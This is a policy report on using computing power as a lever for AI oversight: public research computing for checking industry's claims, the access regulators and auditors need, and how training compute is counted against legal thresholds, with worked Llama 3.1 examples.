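# Computing power as a lever for AI oversight, and the access public bodies need to audit frontier AI

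## What compute is and what it means to audit, monitor or verify AI

Compute governance means overseeing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through rules on computing hardware or information about that hardware. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. It can mean an amount of calculation or the chips that do it, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, records both uses. Governments already subsidise chip factories, pay for supercomputers that academics can use, and restrict exports of the most powerful chips. They have also required companies to report very large AI projects.

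Hardware can also help outsiders check what AI companies say about themselves, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, 2020) argued. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. Three of the paper's ten recommendations concerned hardware: that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips, that at least one AI company measure the compute used for a single project in great detail, and that governments fund far more computing power for academics so that they could test industry's claims themselves. The recommendations do not specify which public bodies should have their own computing power, or which should see records of how companies use theirs.

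### Chips, clusters and rented computing

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine works. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and the US government has since revoked, used both. It set one reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for a training run and another at 10²⁰ operations per second for a group of linked machines, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A group running at full speed with a capacity of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

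An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of these operations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and AI researchers began using them around 2010 to 2012. Google makes its own kind of accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), therefore converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak rate for low-precision arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because a chip's usefulness in practice depends on the work it is doing.

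Engineers link accelerators into a cluster, which behaves as one large computer, and house it in a data centre that supplies power and cooling. The first stage of training a leading model, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in gigawatts of electrical power. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that the later figure corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

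OpenAI owns very little of that hardware. Like its rival Anthropic, it rents most of its computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which run data centres and sell time on them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. In a May 2026 newsletter article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the use of fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A duty on the owners of big data centres would therefore cover some of the same companies as a duty on the developers of big models, but not all of them.

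Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute suits oversight better than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are hard to hide because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or program can pass it on. Chips and the operations they perform can be counted. A handful of firms dominate several steps of chip production. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that some specialised models may be dangerous without needing much of it. Newer techniques further weaken the link between compute and capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Bengio and colleagues report that distillation and methods for spreading training over several sites have made many projects less dependent on large central clusters.

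### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. It begins with pre-training on a vast body of text, images or other data and continues with post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular uses. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A training run uses far more compute than any single answer, but a popular product gives billions of answers, so inference can also require a lot of compute in total.

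The share of compute that goes to each use depends on whose machines are counted. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference, and cited an estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud. For OpenAI alone, Epoch AI estimates that inference and research and development each took about half in 2025. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

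This affects how to read the figures that companies and regulators quote. The "training computation" series published by the statistics site Our World in Data counts the pre-training and fine-tuning of a single model, so its figures are little guide to the rest of the developer's work. The series also makes no adjustment for numerical precision, so a low-precision calculation counts the same as a high-precision one that takes the hardware longer.

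Developers can also trade off training compute against the compute used to run a model. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more compute per answer and improves results in mathematics and programming. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a system that makes many attempts or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a public body that sees only training figures may misjudge what a system can do.

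### Verification, audit and monitoring

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. Mathematical certainty is rarely possible. Suppose a developer announces that it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and followed its own safety policy before release. There are three ways to check these claims, and people often use the terms for them loosely.

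*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" narrowly, to mean confirming that one specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, an outside engineer has verified a claim if they compare the FLOP figure with the cluster's logs and find that the two agree.

An auditor has a wider job. She reads the safety policy, interviews the staff who ran the pre-release tests, examines the results, and judges whether the company did what its policy and the law require. The 2020 definition was already close to this, describing auditing as a structured assessment of whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with principles, regulations or norms. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must come from outside the company and must see much that is not public. They also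 want auditors to apply external standards, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" gives a verifier almost nothing to test.

A government office monitors the cluster if it receives usage figures every month and asks for an explanation when they jump. Monitoring can mean watching an AI system in use, which Bengio and colleagues call continuous monitoring, or tracking chips, compute and the origins of models across the industry, which they list separately as ecosystem monitoring. Monitoring makes up for a weakness of audits, whose conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks when a company changes its model or the software around it.

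Confirming a figure that a company reports does not show whether the company left anything out. The engineer who confirmed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP learned nothing about a second training run that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. A checker who wants high confidence must establish that the company has omitted nothing material, which is much harder than checking what it disclosed.

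### Four things called access

Proposals for oversight often include "access" without specifying what it is access to. The term covers at least four things, each used to answer a different question.

The first is computing power of one's own, which lets somebody with no stake in a claim run the experiment to test it. A university group that doubts a published result needs chips to repeat the work, but academics' supply of compute has grown far more slowly than industry's. Sastry and colleagues list checking companies' claims among the kinds of research that suffer as a result. Chips let a researcher study an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but a closed model stays on its developer's machines.

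Records of compute use show how much compute a company used, on which machines and for what purpose. Brundage and colleagues count among these records allocation logs, records of training runs, hardware configurations, and a reconciliation of what the company declared with what its systems logged. If the developer rents its hardware, the cloud company also has records, which presumably show how many chips the developer had and for how long, though perhaps not what it did with them.

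To find out what a system can do and whether its safeguards work, an examiner needs access to the model itself. Black-box access lets the examiner send it questions and read the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as its intermediate reasoning or the scores it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the parameters. Examiners may also need a version with the safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still be able to answer it.

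Finally, access to premises and hardware can help inspectors check whether the machines and records they are shown are genuine and complete. An inspector might visit a data centre and count the machines. Chips might also produce signed evidence about their own state and the software they run, a technique called remote attestation. Physical inspections have a precedent in arms control, where rival states have inspected each other's missile sites.

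One kind of access can rarely replace another. Even perfect compute logs do not show whether a model can help someone write malware, and an examiner with access to every parameter of one model may not know that another model exists.

### The public bodies and their tasks

Several kinds of public body have a use for such access, and their tasks differ enough that they want different parts of it.

| Public body | Task | Examples | Access it chiefly needs |
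|---|---|---|---|
| Research funders and publicly funded academics | Repeat and test what industry claims | National AI Research Resource (US), AI Research Resource (UK), EuroHPC (EU) | Computing power |
| Testing bodies | Measure what models can do, often before release | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The model |
| Regulators | Set legal duties for developers and enforce them | Authorities applying the EU's AI Act | Records, including test results |
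| Export-control agencies | Decide which foreign buyers may have advanced chips | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Records of sales and users, sometimes premises |
| An international inspectorate | Confirm that parties to an agreement keep it | None so far | Premises, hardware and records |

Unlike the others, funders and academics need no legal power over a company. The American and British research resources exist partly to correct the imbalance between industry's computing power and everyone else's. Testing bodies need developers to share their models, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. There is some evidence that this testing is useful. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American bodies have found safety problems before release that the developers then addressed.

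Regulators use compute mainly to decide whom a rule applies to. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Export-control agencies focus more on where the hardware goes than on any particular model. In October 2022, the US banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and it tightened the rules a year later.

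The inspectorate remains a proposal. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, which could give inspectors a list of chips to count. Brundage and colleagues doubt that competing governments would let each other inspect their AI projects closely, and suggest independent auditors as go-betweens. They also prefer private auditors for domestic oversight, arguing that private firms can pay more for expertise and that spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. If governments follow that advice, some of the access in the table would go to contractors, and the public body would need enough skill to judge their work.

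### What developers keep private

All of these bodies face the same obstacle: the developer controls the model, runs or rents the hardware, keeps the most detailed records, and has commercial reasons to share none of it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* treats many of those reasons as legitimate, because trade secrets have value, records may contain personal information, and some details would help criminals. The same concerns become a problem when they give a company an incentive to escape scrutiny altogether. Bengio and colleagues find that the public knows least about systems that companies use only internally, which outsiders cannot try.

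Outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute AI developers have, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI bases its estimates on electricity, spending and press reports, and simulates thousands of combinations of these inputs to see how much the result could vary. Its 90% range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Part of the uncertainty is about how Google divides its machines between DeepMind, its other businesses and paying customers, which only Google could clarify.

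Disclosure to a government also carries a risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's store of sensitive compute data could become a prime target for spies, so the regulator has to be able to protect the data it requests. When developers give outside assessors access, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Brundage and colleagues observe that the company can then influence the timing and scope of the assessment, and whether anyone publishes the results.

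## From 2020: public computing power for researchers who check industry's claims

In April 2020, when most universities were already falling behind in compute-heavy research, Miles Brundage and his co-authors urged governments to fund computing power for academics. Later that year Ahmed and Wahed, in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They found that large technology firms and the world's 50 top-ranked universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, unexpectedly took off. After analyzing the papers' text, they concluded that access to compute had caused large firms and universities outside the top 50 to diverge. They called this the "compute divide".

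Governments have since put a lot of money into academic computing, mostly to speed up science and help domestic industry. Checking AI companies' claims has remained a minor purpose.

### How far public machines lag behind

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures on ownership, from its dataset of about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. Companies owned less than 40% of the dataset's total computing performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

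The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a single missing machine could change the exact shares. The direction of the change is more certain, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The missing machines are therefore probably mostly private, and the real gap may be wider.

In March 2025 the largest known public machine was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had 22% of the performance of Colossus, the largest known company machine, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus an estimated $7 billion. El Capitan mainly serves nuclear weapons research, so few academics could use it to test AI models. The performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year over the period, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones.

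Nobody seems to have repeated the count by sector since. The 71% that Epoch AI attributes to five American firms at the end of 2025 is a minimum for the private share, since it leaves out all other companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Academics can also rent chips, but Pilz and colleagues judge that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be too expensive for them, which pushes them towards smaller and weaker models.

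### The American and British programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) acts mainly as a broker, giving American researchers, teachers and students access to computing time, data and models that federal agencies, universities and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that leads it, started a pilot in January 2024. According to GovExec (2026), the partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF counts over 25 private partners and over 800 research projects so far.

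In September 2026 NSF made the programme permanent by setting up an operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with a partner in Texas and receive $35 million over five years, as Bruch reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). That money covers operations, management and coordination. It does not pay for research or new hardware, according to the grants site GrantExec's summary of *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Earlier proposals put the cost of a full-scale NAIRR at $2.25 billion, so researchers will still depend on what the partners choose to contribute.

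NAIRR's stated goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust", so a project that tests an industry model would fit them. The other goals concern scientific discovery, training and wider use of shared resources. The centre's deputy director has stressed its fit with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI. Neither NSF nor Bruch reports how many of the projects have tested industry's models.

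Britain has bought its own hardware. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) has two machines. The larger, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and is the country's most powerful public computing facility, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UKRI, the national research funder. The other, Zenith at Cambridge, replaced an older machine, Dawn, on UKRI's list in October 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* put the cost of a planned sixfold increase in AIRR capacity there at £36 million.

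The UK government expects its investment in the Bristol and Cambridge machines to exceed £350 million by 2030. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), it also promised over £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 1.8 times a year. If the leading company machines kept growing at 2.7 times a year, they would be more than 140 times larger after five years, and Britain would fall further behind even if it carried out its plan in full.

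Researchers in British universities, companies and other organisations can apply for computing time, which UKRI measures in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour). The simplest route, Gateway, offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, enough to run four or five chips continuously. Staff review each application lightly and, when there are too many good ones, choose partly by lottery. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours per project and up to 8 million in total. Eight million GPU hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about two months.

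Whether testing a company's model qualifies depends on the route. UKRI's examples of Gateway topics include bias detection and resistance to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, so a safety test could reasonably count. Reviewers also ask how the project would support the government's industrial strategy or its other priorities, and an applicant who wants to check another company's claims may find that hard to answer. The larger call gave priority to engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, and had no category for AI safety.

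This is a little surprising, because safety was part of the original case for the machine. Under the grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, the money should support research "that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". The government has kept to this mainly through its own testing body, the AI Security Institute. The roadmap guarantees the institute dedicated capacity for evaluating models and for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). A university group doing the same work has to compete for capacity with fusion and drug discovery research.

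### Europe's shared machines and California's plan

EuroHPC is a partnership through which the EU and other European countries buy supercomputers and share time on them. Its largest machine, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, cost about €500 million and has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. Researchers and companies in the participating countries, including Britain, can apply for time. The UK government also points to access to EuroHPC's new "AI factories", which combine computing time with practical help for start-ups and researchers. The factories mainly help Europeans to build models and products. An academic who wanted to test an American company's open-weight model could apply for time, but would be competing with other research projects.

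JUPITER matters because Europe had so little computing power before it. In March 2025, before the machine was fully running, Pilz and colleagues' dataset listed the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips in the EU and 850,000 in the United States.

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has not been built yet. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law behind it, SB 53, in September 2025. The law also imposes safety duties on large AI developers. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a consortium will design the cluster, but only once lawmakers provide the money. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says on its undated website that lawmakers have not yet done so, and that the 14-member consortium cannot convene until they do.

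The consortium's plan is nevertheless due by 1 January 2027. The law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires it to survey the computing platforms California already has and to estimate the cost of building and maintaining a new one. The State of California's report tracker lists the deadline but no report. Supporters at the Economic Security Project describe CalCompute as a resource for start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs. Until the consortium meets, there are no rules on who may apply to use CalCompute or whether they may use it to test industry's models.

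### What a public machine could check

A rough calculation of how long Isambard-AI would need to repeat the training run of Llama 3.1 405B shows which kinds of checking these machines make possible. Meta released this open-weight model, which has 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 and reported that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The machine's chips are closely related to the H100, and the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) calls them H100s. Pilz and colleagues put the peak speed of Colossus, which has 200,000 chips of this class, at 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴ per chip. At that speed, the machine's 5,448 chips have a combined peak of 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. (The government's figure for AIRR is about four times as high, presumably because it counts less precise arithmetic.) Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so Pilz and colleagues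 assume that training achieves 40% of the peak, which here is 2.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At this rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 17.6 million seconds, or about 204 days.

Isambard-AI would therefore have to turn away all other users for nearly seven months to repeat one training run from 2024. JUPITER would take about six and a half weeks. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the old American reporting threshold, would take Isambard-AI about 18 months. These figures exclude failed attempts and the experiments that precede a final run. Companies have much more capacity for both. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

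Testing the finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), while running the model takes about two. If a tester puts 10,000 questions to Llama 3.1 405B and each question and its answer total 2,000 tokens, the test needs 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chips often work less efficiently when answering questions than when training, so the table assumes they reach 4% of their peak speed for this task and 40% for the others.

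| Task on Isambard-AI | FLOP | GPU hours | Compared with what AIRR offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole training run | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 27 million | More than three times the entire 2026 open access call |
| Train a model with one-hundredth of the compute | 3.8 × 10²³ | 270,000 | About a fifth of the largest award in that call |
| Fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 170 | Under 2% of a Gateway award |
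| Put 10,000 questions to the model | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 110 | About 1% of a Gateway award |

By this estimate, the test uses less than 1/200,000 of the computing power of the training run. If the model reasoned for a hundred times as long, the test would use about 11,000 GPU hours, slightly more than one Gateway award. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, also takes little enough computing power that a small team can use it to find out how easily somebody could remove a model's safeguards.

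Checking some claims does require training new models. If a developer announces that a new method halves the cost of training, or that filtering the data made its model safer, an outsider needs to train at least two models and compare them. A large AIRR award would be enough to do this at a hundredth of the original size. The developer could still object that the result would have been different at full size, and nobody outside industry could easily prove otherwise.

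All of this works only because Meta published Llama's parameters. For a closed model, the tester needs the developer's permission and perhaps money for usage fees, no matter how much public hardware is available.

### Whether compute is what holds academics back

University researchers have largely stopped producing the biggest models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) grouped notable models by the type of institution that made them and the compute they used. They found that purely academic teams became rarer in compute-intensive work as the divide in compute grew, especially in work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Pilz and colleagues cite the resulting figures, which show that academic institutions produced about 65% of large-scale models in 2012 and 10% in 2023.

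That is a correlation, and Besiroglu and colleagues describe it as one, writing that the divide "coincided" with the academics' retreat. Professors may also have lost students and colleagues to company salaries, or decided that a university had little to add to a race between rich firms. Academic groups may also lack engineers who specialise in the hardware, as the paper mentions, and free chips would not solve that problem.

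AI researchers themselves give compute less weight. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 400 of them for *The Main Resource is the Human*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked how much compute the researchers used, how much it mattered to progress in AI, and whether a lack of it constrained their work. Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub in *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) that they wanted to hear about these constraints directly from researchers.

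A later paper from the same team, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), draws on more than 500 responses. The respondents worried more about finding talented people and good data than about compute, and academics differed little from people in industry. Researchers who already used a lot of compute were the exception and wanted more of it. Both the paper and the earlier report rest on one survey, which the team ran in June and July 2022 (CSET, *Compute Survey 2022*), so the paper does not independently confirm the report.

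Some of the answers point the other way. *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that over three-quarters of researchers cited trouble getting enough compute when asked why they had revised projects. While 59% thought compute had contributed most to AI progress over the past ten years, only 40% expected the same of the next ten. Perhaps researchers often shrink projects to fit the machines they have, which would explain how compute can shape what they study without being their biggest complaint.

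The survey has two weaknesses as a guide to what researchers who check industry's claims need. It predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which far more researchers turned to large language models. It also covered the whole field, and someone who gave up on large models years ago has little reason to report a shortage of chips. The people most likely to test a frontier model resemble the heavy users who did want more computing power. A funder reading these results would naturally want a newer survey of that group before being confident either way, but none has appeared that covers safety researchers and auditors separately.

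### The case against public machines, and the replies

Buying chips is politically easier than training or attracting skilled people, but Musser drew on his survey to argue in an opinion article for The Hill that policy should serve the whole AI field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models". Gelles and colleagues add that subsidised compute could worsen inequality if talent and data remain scarce, presumably because groups that already have both would make the best use of the chips.

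This is a good argument about how to help AI research in general, but it carries less weight for checking claims, because the few anomalous models are the ones whose makers' claims most need checking. The shortage of people still matters for checking. AIRR awards provide computing time but no money, so a group that cannot pay an engineer may be unable to use its award. NAIRR's new centre will offer training and user support, which should help beginners more than it helps a team that needs another full-time member.

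Public machines also age quickly. In July 2025 the UK government warned that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Renting would spare the government from owning obsolete hardware. Its plan for AIRR combines renting and owning, with cloud services for bursts of demand and its own machines for large training jobs. Most tests need only a few chips for a short time, so renting may suit the researchers who run them more than it suits people who train models.

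Renting would, however, deepen dependence on a few suppliers. Nvidia made the chips in Isambard-AI and JUPITER and is a partner in NAIRR. The Economic Security Project supports CalCompute partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the market for the computing power that advanced AI needs. Britain has made supplier diversity a principle of its purchasing, and Zenith, which Cambridge built in partnership with AMD, shows that Britain can follow that principle.

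Having a second chipmaker does not reduce the conflict of interest in NAIRR, where OpenAI and Microsoft help provide resources to researchers who may want to test their products. A company could affect the results by choosing which models to offer and how much researchers can use them, even if it never blocked a project critical of it. But excluding developers would take away one of the few ways academics can study closed models.

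Miles Brundage and his co-authors wanted academics to have computing power so that they could test industry's claims, and the strongest complaint is that the money goes to building AI and using it in science instead. In June 2026 the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* offered small companies up to 20,000 GPU hours for developing products, twice what a researcher could get through Gateway. Defenders can fairly reply that people who have built models are better at testing them, and that medical research is a good use of public money, but neither point requires researchers who check AI companies' claims to compete with drug discovery for the same hours. Britain already reserves capacity for the AI Security Institute, and it could do the same for these researchers without taking much from other users. One per cent of the 2026 open access call would have been 80,000 GPU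 hours, enough for about 700 tests of 10,000 questions each.

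## From 2020: counting compute, and the reporting duties built on the count

Researchers can use a public supercomputer to test a model, but the tests do not show how much compute the developer used to make it. In 2020 even companies willing to publish that figure had no standard way to calculate it. Miles Brundage and his co-authors hoped a detailed account of one project would show whether a standard was feasible, but they did not want to require such accounts from everyone.

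Since 2023, the United States, the European Union, California and New York have each used an amount of training compute to decide which developers must give information to a government or the public. They did so before there was a standard way to count compute. Developers calculate their own training compute, and two careful people can get different figures.

### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model's design and the rule of about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of the six (a multiplication and an addition) go into the model's prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards:

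training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, is the hardest of the four quantities to find out. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models but said they were unsure of the best figure. In *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as typical for large runs and prefers the first method wherever the developer has published enough detail.

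According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying that by six and by the model's 405 billion parameters gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own total.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ seconds. Nvidia puts the chip's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta measured its utilisation. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Meta measured utilisation of 38–43%. At 40%, the total is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% more than the first method gives.

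Two known omissions explain most of the difference. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and says useful training took up just over 90% of the elapsed time, so subtracting a tenth of the hours lowers the hardware estimate to about 4.0 × 10²⁵. The first formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others around it. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for the same model gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is about 9% more per token than the formula gives, and attention would account for roughly that much. At Nvidia's rate, 15.6 trillion tokens require 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

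The methods' results differ more for the smaller models in the family. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for each model and that its chips always ran at 40% of their peak speed.

| Model | From parameters and tokens (FLOP) | From chip hours (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |
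| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

Meta's utilisation figures cover only the largest model, so 40% may be too high for the other two, but an outsider with only the model card could not tell. The difference matters for the 70-billion-parameter model in the middle row, which is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by one method and almost exactly on it by the other.

Most leading developers publish neither tokens nor chip hours, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. These estimates can't be used to show that compute predicts capability, because they already assume it does. Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade, for which it gives GPT-4 as an example, has a 90% range that extends by a factor of 31 in either direction. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA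 for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A range that wide around his figure runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider could not be confident which side of any current legal threshold the model falls on.

### What belongs in the total

Number formats cause some of the largest mistakes. An H100's peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so using the 8-bit peak by mistake would double the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B to 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, but some sources count it as one, which halves the total.

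A developer must also decide which work counts as training. The most detailed official answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, whatever the number format, with several exceptions.

| Compute spent on | Does it count towards the EU threshold? |
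|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Experiments that improve the model only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Training the larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
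| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training, and generating it can add a lot to the compute total. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B wrote ten trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, the writing would take 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer kept the best trillion tokens, training a model of the same size on them would take only 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that made all ten trillion tokens public could leave the 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP out of its count. The Commission allows this because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data, but it means that whether the same computation counts depends on whether the data is public.

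Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Suppose the developer trains on one in every ten tokens that the model generates. Each token used for training then requires 26 operations per parameter, six for training on it and twenty for generating all ten tokens. The usual formula counts only the six, so it misses more than three-quarters of the compute. The hardware method tends to overestimate, because chips often run at much lower utilisation when generating text than in training. The Commission's general rule would appear to include all the attempts, although the guidelines do not mention them separately.

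Under the Commission's rule, compute used in a failed run counts if the developer builds the next model on the run's saved parameters, but not if the engineers only learned something from it. Usually, only the developer's own files will show which of these happened.

Reused models matter most when one company modifies another's. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a rough test is that the modifying company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use 10²⁵ FLOP to improve that model without taking on a provider's duties under this test, even though training a new model with the same amount would reach the EU's threshold.

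The Commission lets developers choose their method, provided they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report and write down their assumptions. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model whose true figure is just above 10²⁵. This margin hardly matters for the largest models, but it leaves room for argument about models near the threshold, whose developers have the most reason to prefer a lower estimate.

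### Comparing one project with the machines available

Brundage and his co-authors suggested in 2020 that an auditor might uncover a company's unreported work by noticing that it had more computing power than it reported using on a project. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B can illustrate this. Meta used up to 16,384 of the 24,576 chips in its cluster to train the model. The training used 30.84 million hours of chip time, which would take 78 days on 16,384 chips. Suppose that a developer owned only this cluster and reported only this project for a 90-day quarter.

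| | Chip hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 53.1 million | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reported for the project | 30.8 million | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Unexplained | 22.2 million | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

The missing hours would be enough to train a second model with more than three times the compute of the EU threshold, or to run a popular chatbot. If chips reach only 4% of their peak when generating answers, a low but plausible figure, the finished model could produce about 3.9 trillion tokens in 22.2 million hours, or some 43 million answers a day at 1,000 tokens each. The same gap would also appear if the chips had stood idle for part of the time or run hundreds of small experiments.

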